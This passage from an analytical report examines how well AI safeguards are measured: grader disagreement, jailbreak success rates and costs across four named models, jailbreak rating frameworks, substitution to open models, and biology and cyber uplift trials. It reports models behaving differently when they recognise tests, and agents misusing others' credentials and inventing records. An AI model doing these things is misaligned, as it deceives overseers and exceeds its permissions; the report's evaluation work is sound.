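The correction reverses the order of the top two categories. In the printed figures, violence and extremism is the most frequent problem, at nearly ten times the rate of sexual content. After recalculation, sexual content is about six times as frequent as violence and extremism, even though the model refuses it more often. Yu and colleagues' general point still holds, since categories whose refusal rates differ by only 17 percentage points differ in frequency by a factor of about 800.

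The adjusted figures remain a poor guide to harm. They give every answer that isn't a refusal the same weight, whether it helps someone hurt themselves or tells an explicit story. They also depend on the assumption that the model refuses real requests in each category as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests. The prevalence figures come from general conversations, so they may not represent rare attackers well, and these attackers also change what they send when a safeguard blocks them.

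### Graders that disagree about harm

Researchers often use another AI model to judge whether each answer in a test is harmful, and that model's mistakes can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 225 automated attacks on each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An AI grader rated 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but when a researcher read those answers, none contained usable harmful content. Many were refusals written in the format the attacker had requested, and the grader had credited them for following instructions. For GPT-4o, the manual check lowered the success rate only from 61% to 46%. On the usual measure, the grader's success rate, Claude Sonnet 4 therefore looked about two-thirds as vulnerable as GPT-4o, although the manual check found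 usable harmful content only in GPT-4o's answers.

The zero is less certain than it looks because only one person checked the answers, reading each once and skipping those the grader had already rated as unsuccessful. Three other automated graders, using a stricter scoring guide, put Claude Sonnet 4's rate between 1.9% and 11.6%. Those results still support the conclusion that 40% was far too high and that GPT-4o did worse.

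Graders can also understate harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader scored all of them and judged 167 to be harmful. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard. One of Riegler and colleagues' graders likewise refused to score 51 answers, 41 of them from GPT-4o. A grader with its own safeguards may be most likely to refuse when an answer is dangerous, so its missing scores may not be a random sample.

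Automated graders can give different results even when they score every answer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. A researcher had labelled 4.2% of the Llama 2 answers and 5.0% of the Llama 3 answers as harmful. The graders' rates of harmful answers ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader gave Llama 2 a higher rate, another gave Llama 3 a higher rate, and the other six showed little difference.

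A grader can be very poor even when its overall rate is about right. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 of the answers, close to the researcher's 48. But it missed 35 of those 48 and flagged 45 that the researcher considered harmless, mostly refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Most of the answers it missed were misinformation, for which the tool has no category.

Some of these disagreements come from mistakes, and others from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which some graders counted as a successful attack and others treated as parody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The measured success rate also depends on the scoring cutoff. When one grader rated answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success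 rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence if its grader misses harmful answers. Another of the eight graders, the HarmBench classifier, missed 21 of the 48 harmful answers. If it missed the same share in a test of 520 prompts and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1% instead of 0.57%.

Even a perfect grader would judge text, not its consequences. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that a low score does not guarantee safety and a high score is not evidence that harm has occurred. In some conversations, refusing can be harmful. Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that would do well on a test that counts refusals because it declines every question about suicide, but would fail to direct a person in crisis towards help.

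### Behaviour in tests and in production

The most direct way to find out whether test results carry over to real use is to compare behaviour in both. OpenAI did this for models that often reason about how they are being evaluated, checking whether they respected warnings in tests and in comparable situations in production. The models respected warnings more often in production. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Its experiments suggest that the model's interpretation of the test's purpose explains part of the difference.

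Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though they gave the wrong failure rate. A ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, but estimating residual harm requires the rate itself. OpenAI's account doesn't give the size of the gap between the test and production rates, so nobody can use it to correct other results. The comparison concerns how models behave on their own initiative. Safeguards against attackers could show a different pattern, because attackers search for whatever the test missed.

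Watching models in production has limits, too. Users and tasks change, which makes it hard to compare one model with the next. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next. Rare failures may not appear for a long time.

OpenAI reduces the first of these problems by removing identifying details from real conversations and having different models continue them from the same point. If the task involves tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. Each model then faces the same realistic work, but inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. More capable models are better at spotting these inconsistencies, so a test that was realistic for one model may not be for its successor.

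To find rare failures, OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to complete a task and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the agents keep changing the situation until something goes wrong.

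### Success, failure and the whole system

One harmful answer that testers can reproduce proves that the safeguards can fail, however many earlier tests they passed. Proving that they don't fail is much harder, because it requires evidence about every part of the system that a user can reach, including the filters around the model, the tools it can use, and the monitoring that might lead to a ban.

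Researchers have often tested only the model. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) criticises earlier studies for reporting high jailbreak success rates against models without the filters that developers normally add. Such studies can make a product look less safe than it is. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming should cover the deployed system, including the detection and banning of malicious users.

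Testing a model alone can also miss dangers that appear when it is part of a larger system. Riegler and colleagues built a program around a very small language model to look for software flaws. The program included a collection of known attack patterns and a tool that checked whether a suspected flaw really caused a crash. It found all nine flaws the researchers had planted. Without the program's hand-built parts, the same model found none that a crash confirmed.

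Two safeguards can both stop every attack in a test and still provide very different assurance. *The Same Zero* (2026) examines defences for AI agents, including one that relies on a platform's records to check whether the user confirmed an action. No attacks succeeded while those records were intact, but 8.8% succeeded when attackers forged 10% of the confirmations. The defence's perfect result depended on nobody tampering with the records, so a developer relying on it also has to show that the records are secure.

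A successful jailbreak is also limited evidence, because it shows that a safeguard can fail but not how much attackers gain. In June 2026 the United States government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone to comply. Riegler and colleagues report that, as Anthropic understood it, the reason was a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The dispute was over how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

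The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic then proposed a scale that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time without extra expertise, so the score comes much closer to measuring uplift than an ordinary attack success rate does. The scale is an early draft, which Anthropic is developing with partners that have access to its restricted models.

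### Making results comparable

AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, has asked which measures of a safeguard's strength developers should use, and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. Kaur offers one way to set a threshold. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the developer initially thinks its model is equally likely to be either. The evidence should then favour safety by at least 100 to 1 before release. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the developer needs 915 tests without a failure to reach that ratio. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs 9,204, and if they are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs 92,097.

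Few companies publish enough for an outsider to apply such a rule. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of failures and trials. None reported how closely related the prompts were. Kaur recommends publishing these figures for each type of harm, along with the number of responses per prompt, an upper bound on the failure rate, and the test's success rate against a positive control. Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test.

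Graders need similar documentation. Wan and colleagues suggest that researchers state what they count as harmful, check their grader against a small set of human labels, and publish its instructions, version and scoring cutoff. Researchers comparing models should also check whether a second grader ranks the models the same way. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Otherwise, a safeguard that blocks everything gets a perfect score. *The Same Zero* describes a defence for AI agents that had this problem. In its strict mode it blocked every legitimate action, and in its permissive mode 98.4% of attacks succeeded.

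A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest even if its reporting improves, and Business Standard notes that much testing still takes place inside the companies. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret and assess whether each test is strong enough for the claim it supports. For the rarest failures, no practical set of prompts will be large enough, and Kaur advises saying so openly and naming the other evidence the developer is relying on.

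## Blocked users who turn to other models or methods

A safeguard can stop every harmful request it receives and still prevent little harm if the people it blocks get the same help elsewhere. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, download a model to run at home, or pay a human hacker. The share of blocked people who succeed, called the substitution rate, depends on how good the alternatives are, how much money, time and risk they involve, whether the blocked person knows about them, and how determined that person is. The simple model uses a fixed number for this rate.

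There are few direct measurements of whether blocked AI users turn to other models or methods. The best evidence comes from terrorism, suicide and ordinary crime, where researchers have tracked what people did after one method became harder to use.

### Airport metal detectors

In January 1973, American airports began screening all passengers for weapons. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, counted 11 hijackings from 1973 to 1976. From the pattern up to 1972, Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more if airports had not introduced screening and the chance of catching a hijacker had stayed the same.

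Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack after each of six policies began. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type, and a statistical model in which the number of attacks of one type could depend on earlier numbers of the others. Hijackings fell after the introduction of metal detectors, but other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Stronger defences at US embassies led to fewer attacks on the buildings but more assassinations of officials outside them.

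The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise in other attacks may have had causes unrelated to metal detectors. It also counted attacks rather than deaths, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit was lost when attackers switched methods. Still, the pattern makes sense for organised groups with political demands, which had other ways to take hostages. Many American hijackers of the period wanted only to get to Cuba, and kidnapping an official would not have helped them do that. Metal detectors could therefore prevent most of the harm from hijackers who wanted transport, but much less of the harm from organised political groups.

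### Coal gas in Britain

British homes once burned coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. In 1963 this gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then moved to cleaner production methods and later to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. The episode is close to a natural experiment because the industry switched for commercial reasons and the change reached homes whether or not anyone in them was at risk.

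Kreitman (1976), in *The Coal Gas Story*, compared suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 with the falling carbon monoxide content of coal gas. As the carbon monoxide content fell, so did suicides involving gas among men and women of all ages. Suicides by other methods rose in some groups, but total suicides fell. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, followed the suicide figures for England and Wales to 1975.

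| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| All other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

If substitution caused the whole increase in suicides by other methods, it offset about 14% of the fall in gas suicides. The true figure could be lower because the population also grew. It could be higher if suicides by other methods would otherwise have declined, but suicide was increasing in most other European countries at the time. Better mental health care is unlikely to explain the overall fall because it should have reduced suicides by other methods too.

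Suicidal crises often pass, and a person who meets an obstacle during one may not look for a way around it. Removing a single method has therefore prevented many deaths, even though other methods remained available. This suggests that AI safeguards may protect people in crisis, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop criminals who plan for months.

### Ordinary crime

Criminologists call substitution *displacement*. If a council puts cameras in a car park, thieves may move to the next street, work at a different time or steal something else. But crime can also fall in places the cameras don't reach, because thieves are unsure where the protection ends. Criminologists call this *diffusion of benefits*.

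*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Of the 574 observations in which displacement or diffusion could have appeared, 26% showed displacement, where crime shifts elsewhere or takes another form, and 27% showed diffusion, where crime also falls beyond what the measure targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

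The 26% is the share of observations that showed any displacement, not the share of crimes that moved, so it can't be used as the substitution rate. The review may also miss some displacement because evaluators usually look for it in neighbouring areas, and their figures would not include a thief who takes up fraud. Even so, the review is good evidence against assuming that blocked offenders always find another target.

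Switching is easier for a blocked AI user, who may only have to open another chatbot in a new browser tab, than for a burglar, who has to travel to a new area and learn its risks. Displacement is therefore probably more common among people misusing AI, at least when they know that another model will help.

### Four models with unequal safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much the alternative models differ in their resistance to jailbreaks. It ran the same set of attacks against four leading models, using requests related to cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. It then estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find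 one.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,000 |

All four models have safeguards, so coverage measured by counting protected models would be 100%. But an attacker who would be satisfied with any of them can choose Grok 4.5, which costs the least to break, at $58. Making Claude Fable 5 twice as hard to break would not change that minimum cost. Bringing Grok 4.5 up to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise it to $278, and bringing both up to the level of the other two would raise it to more than $14,000.

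FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. This is plausible, but the comparison did not test it. FAR.AI also didn't measure how useful the answers would have been to a real attacker. If the weakly protected models were also less capable, an attacker who switched to one would get less useful help. The $58 figure is the cost of a search with FAR.AI's own software, so an attacker without it might need longer or never succeed.

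FAR.AI notes that an attacker who tries many models risks being noticed by security staff, which is a reason for developers to share warnings about banned users.

A blocked user can also stay with the same model and keep trying. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found through its tracker that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

### Open-weight models

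Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest alternatives to control. The developer can't ban someone who has a copy, monitor what they do with it or add a better filter later. How much these models reduce the effectiveness of safeguards on other models depends mainly on how capable the open-weight models are.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST, the US standards agency, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests, but it was worse at them than its main American rivals. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Someone who switched to it from one of those models would have met little resistance but received less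 help.

Closed models' advantage is temporary. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already copied.

Some open models may also have gained some of their ability from the closed models they compete with. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. If developers can do this on a large scale, a closed model with strong safeguards can help to create an open model that blocked users can turn to instead.

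Moonshot took a different approach to safety with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the data and practice environments it used in training, while keeping the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the limits of cyber capability.

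This safeguard has complete coverage because every downloaded copy has the same reduced ability, but its effect is modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

The effect could be larger in an attack with many steps. If an attack required five such tasks without retries, a model that succeeds at each one 90.5% of the time would complete all five 61% of the time, while a model that succeeds 81% of the time would complete them 35% of the time. Real attackers can usually retry a failed step, which would narrow the gap. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also train the missing knowledge back into the model.

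### Resold access and criminal markets

Cheap alternatives appear to have contributed to a recent increase in cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets programs send requests to a model, and a reseller gives customers access to it through accounts that aren't their own.

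The hacking software began as a legitimate tool for testing organisations' defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch found such programs running on 8,105 host computers. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

An attacker who buys access from a reseller avoids identity checks and can replace a banned account, but the developer's filters may still screen the requests. An attacker who runs another company's open model avoids the developer's identity checks, bans and filters. The developer can respond to resellers by getting better at detecting shared or stolen accounts, but it can do very little about the open model.

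Attackers can also buy alternatives instead of finding or building them themselves. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. One skilled person can thus supply many people who don't know how to get past a safeguard, so most people's lack of expertise provides less protection.

None of this shows how many attackers first tried a protected model and were refused. Some may have chosen an open model because it was cheaper. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The alternatives mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, so attacks can increase even while safeguards keep criminals from getting the most advanced help that leading models could give.

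### AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

In April 2024, ten companies jointly committed to preventing the use of their AI tools for child sexual abuse. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The child-protection charity Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human led the initiative. Among other things, the companies promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, assess models for child safety before release, and continue to act against misuse after release.

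Known AI-generated abuse imagery has since increased sharply. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, confirmed 245 reports containing AI-generated imagery in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. It found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law.

The foundation has mainly pointed to freely available models. Its 2023 report *How AI Is Being Abused to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* said that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, undetected. This gave them an alternative to the main commercial services before the companies made their commitment. In January 2026, the foundation also reported illegal images that appeared to come from Grok, whose developer, xAI, was not among the ten companies.

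However, the commitment does cover some freely available models, because Stability AI signed it. But people had been downloading the company's image models since 2022, and it could not recall those copies when it signed in 2024. The foundation also doesn't break down its published totals by tool, so they can't be used to calculate what share came from companies that had signed.

Much of the imagery therefore probably came from tools beyond the signatories' control, but the figures are not evidence that the commitment drove people to those tools. Much of the increase in videos is probably due to realistic video generation, which barely existed in early 2024. The safeguards may have stopped many people who tried an ordinary commercial service and did not try another tool. Those people would not appear in the counts, and the number of companies that signed cannot be used to estimate how many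 there were.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a Jailbreak Rating Framework that takes alternatives into account when developers assess a newly discovered jailbreak. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has four scores, each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| What the score measures | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
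|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Ability similar to that of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

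The first two scores describe how serious the jailbreak is, and the other two describe how likely attackers are to find and use it. The four scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence because it limits how high or low the final rating can be. A jailbreak that gets a model to overload a website with traffic, for example, adds little capability if criminals can already buy that service or get it from a less protected model. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

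The draft resembles the scale that Anthropic proposed in July, which also compares a jailbreak with existing tools. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how that baseline changes over time. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating. If a model found it today, the gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects it.

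Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5's filters to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. If other models can already find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let defenders use Claude to find and fix it. Blocking these requests would inconvenience defenders while attackers used other models.

This approach has a weakness when several developers use it at once. Suppose two models have equal hacking ability and equally poor safeguards. A jailbreak of either adds nothing to what an attacker could get from the other, so both jailbreaks might score zero for capability gain. Neither developer would have an urgent reason to act, although fixing both models would take the ability away from attackers. The Forum says that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. A regulator could address the problem by also scoring the jailbreaks as a group.

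Because the baseline moves, the scores are also unsuitable for tracking harm over time. If open models improve, jailbreaks of leading models will tend to score lower even though attackers have become more capable. A yearly drop in critical jailbreaks could therefore result from better safeguards or better alternatives.

### When partial coverage still helps

The value of protecting only some models depends on how many models a blocked user will try. Suppose five models are equally useful to criminals, and a developer's safeguard always works on the models that have it. Users choose models at random, without knowing which ones have the safeguard. The table gives the share of users who end up without help.

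| Models with safeguards | Users who try one model | Users who try up to two | Users who try all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each additional protected model is equally valuable if users give up after one refusal, but if they try every model, there is no benefit until the last one is protected. Substitution also falls as coverage rises. Among users who try up to two models, all those blocked at first get help on their second try if only one model has safeguards, but only a quarter do if four have them. A calculation that assumes a constant substitution rate will therefore underestimate the benefit of closing the last gaps.

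The table assumes that users don't know which models are unprotected. If they do, even someone willing to try only one model can choose the weakest. A public ranking such as FAR.AI's puts pressure on developers with poor safeguards, but it also gives attackers some of this information. FAR.AI withheld the operational details and told the companies before publishing, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

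Partial coverage also helps when the alternatives are worse. In the earlier example, an attempt succeeded 10% of the time with AI help and 5% without it. If blocked users move to a weaker model that gives them a 7% chance, the safeguard still removes three-fifths of their uplift.

Safeguards can also delay misuse. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that developers' guardrails will not work in the long term because of smaller, cheaper open models. That is probably right about any particular ability, since open models will eventually acquire it. But the leading models keep improving, so they tend to have some abilities that no open model offers yet. If the gap is four to seven months, safeguards on the leading models give defenders about that long to use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Delay is less useful against biological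 weapons, because a software update cannot make people immune to a pathogen.

Partial coverage is least useful against a small number of determined attackers who have a good alternative. Strengthening the weakest model would work better against them. FAR.AI proposes doing this through a minimum standard based on defences that other developers already use. A government could buy products only from companies that meet such a standard. This would put pressure on companies that want the contracts, but not on those that give their models away.

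Before setting a coverage target, a developer could test how easily blocked users can switch to other models or methods. It could ask red-teamers to complete a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, using any public model or tool except the developer's own model. The share who finish, and the extra time they need, would indicate how much the safeguard slows a determined person. If nearly all finish within an hour, extending the safeguard to the developer's remaining traffic would do little to stop such people.

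## Harm factors outside the AI system

Coverage figures don't include what happens after an AI system gives a harmful answer. A person who wants to use the answer to hurt others still has to act on it. Making a dangerous virus takes skill, equipment and materials, and breaking into a bank's network requires the bank's defences to fail. When the user is the person at risk, as when a chatbot responds badly to someone thinking about suicide, the result depends on how vulnerable that person is and whether anyone else is there to help.

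Suppose an attack has two stages, planning and execution, and AI help raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 80%. If only 5% of people can carry out a sound plan, the chance of a successful attack rises from 1% to 4%. The risk quadruples, but the increase is three percentage points, while a test of planning alone would show an increase of 60. If new equipment later let half of people carry out a sound plan, 40% of attacks would succeed, with no change in the AI system's test scores or safeguard coverage.

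### Uplift trials

An *uplift trial* measures how AI help changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without AI, then compare the results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that the group without AI keep web search and other ordinary tools. Otherwise, the measured effect would include help that a search engine could have given. They also recommend having the AI system attempt the task alone, to find out whether people add anything to its work.

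Their main measure is the *uplift ratio*:

*U* = performance with AI / performance without AI

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has given people a new ability. The ratio can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 10% to 20% gives a ratio of only 2 but produces 250 times as many extra successes for the same number of attempts. An estimate of harm therefore needs both success rates.

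Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. How well the results apply to building a real weapon depends on how closely the tasks resemble it. Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they give a fivefold increase as an example of such an effect.

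### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a Massachusetts non-profit, ran an uplift trial in a working biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

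Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

AI may have provided a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

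Since the classifiers were off, they can't explain the low success rate. A developer running the same trial with its classifiers on might have seen the same result and credited the classifiers.

Written tests from the same period gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices attempted eight sets of biology problems on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. One set was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without a human. Even before any laboratory work, novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability, because they didn't ask the right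 questions or didn't recognise the right answers.

Many people took the laboratory result as evidence that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) had already described skill rather than knowledge as the usual barrier for untrained people. If that is right, better models would add little risk until they could teach physical technique.

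A reanalysis of the Active Site trial weakens this explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, the original figures implied that 56 people with AI had planned correctly but only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions.

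The trial is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated what novices could do with mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about late-2026 models. If bad advice was part of the obstacle, better models remove that part without anyone becoming more skilled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and using full trials only for spot checks. That would be much faster, but it requires a known relationship between scores and uplift, and there are so far too few laboratory trials to establish one.

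The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes comparing each expert's performance on matched tasks with and without AI. It also criticizes the trial for blocking messaging and forum posts, which a real attacker could use. Allowing them might have raised success in both groups, and it isn't obvious which would have gained more.

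Anthropic appears to have less reassuring evidence. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's strict biological safeguards were a response to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and to possible attempts at misuse that it had blocked. Amodei gave no figures there, so his account is hard to weigh against the Active Site result. Anthropic may have tested newer models, more experienced people or easier tasks.

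Trials of chatbots may also miss risks from AI agents that operate other software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent combined with specialised biological tools may have abilities that testers miss when they examine the agent or the tools alone.

### Defended targets

In cybersecurity, AI can carry out much of the attack itself, so the user's skill matters less and the target's defences matter more. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated networks after gaining initial access. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. The institute cautioned that its evidence does not show how the models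 would perform against defended company systems.

That difference could be very large. Suppose a model completes an attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching, and a company's security team has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping it at each of 32 steps. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed is 0.9³², or about 3%, so only about 2% of attacks succeed. If somewhat weaker monitoring lowers the team's chance to 5% at each step, the same model succeeds about 12% of the time, or about six times as often.

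The example assumes that a model is equally likely to be noticed at every step and that staff have time to respond. A model that works faster than staff can respond, or that learns to avoid attention, would do better than the example suggests.

### Conversations about suicide

The number of people who use a system can turn a very small failure rate into a large number of failures. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 the service had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The February update did not give a new share. If the old one still held, the number of people was:

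900 million × 0.0015 = 1.35 million a week

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 630,000 people, some of them also counted in the previous estimate. Jason Nagata, a professor who studies young people's use of technology, made the same point about scale in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, and added that AI can broaden access to mental health support.

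The estimate of 0.15% is uncertain because such conversations are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 users were discussing suicidal plans, a detector that found 90 of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag about 190 people, fewer than half of them correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find most of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

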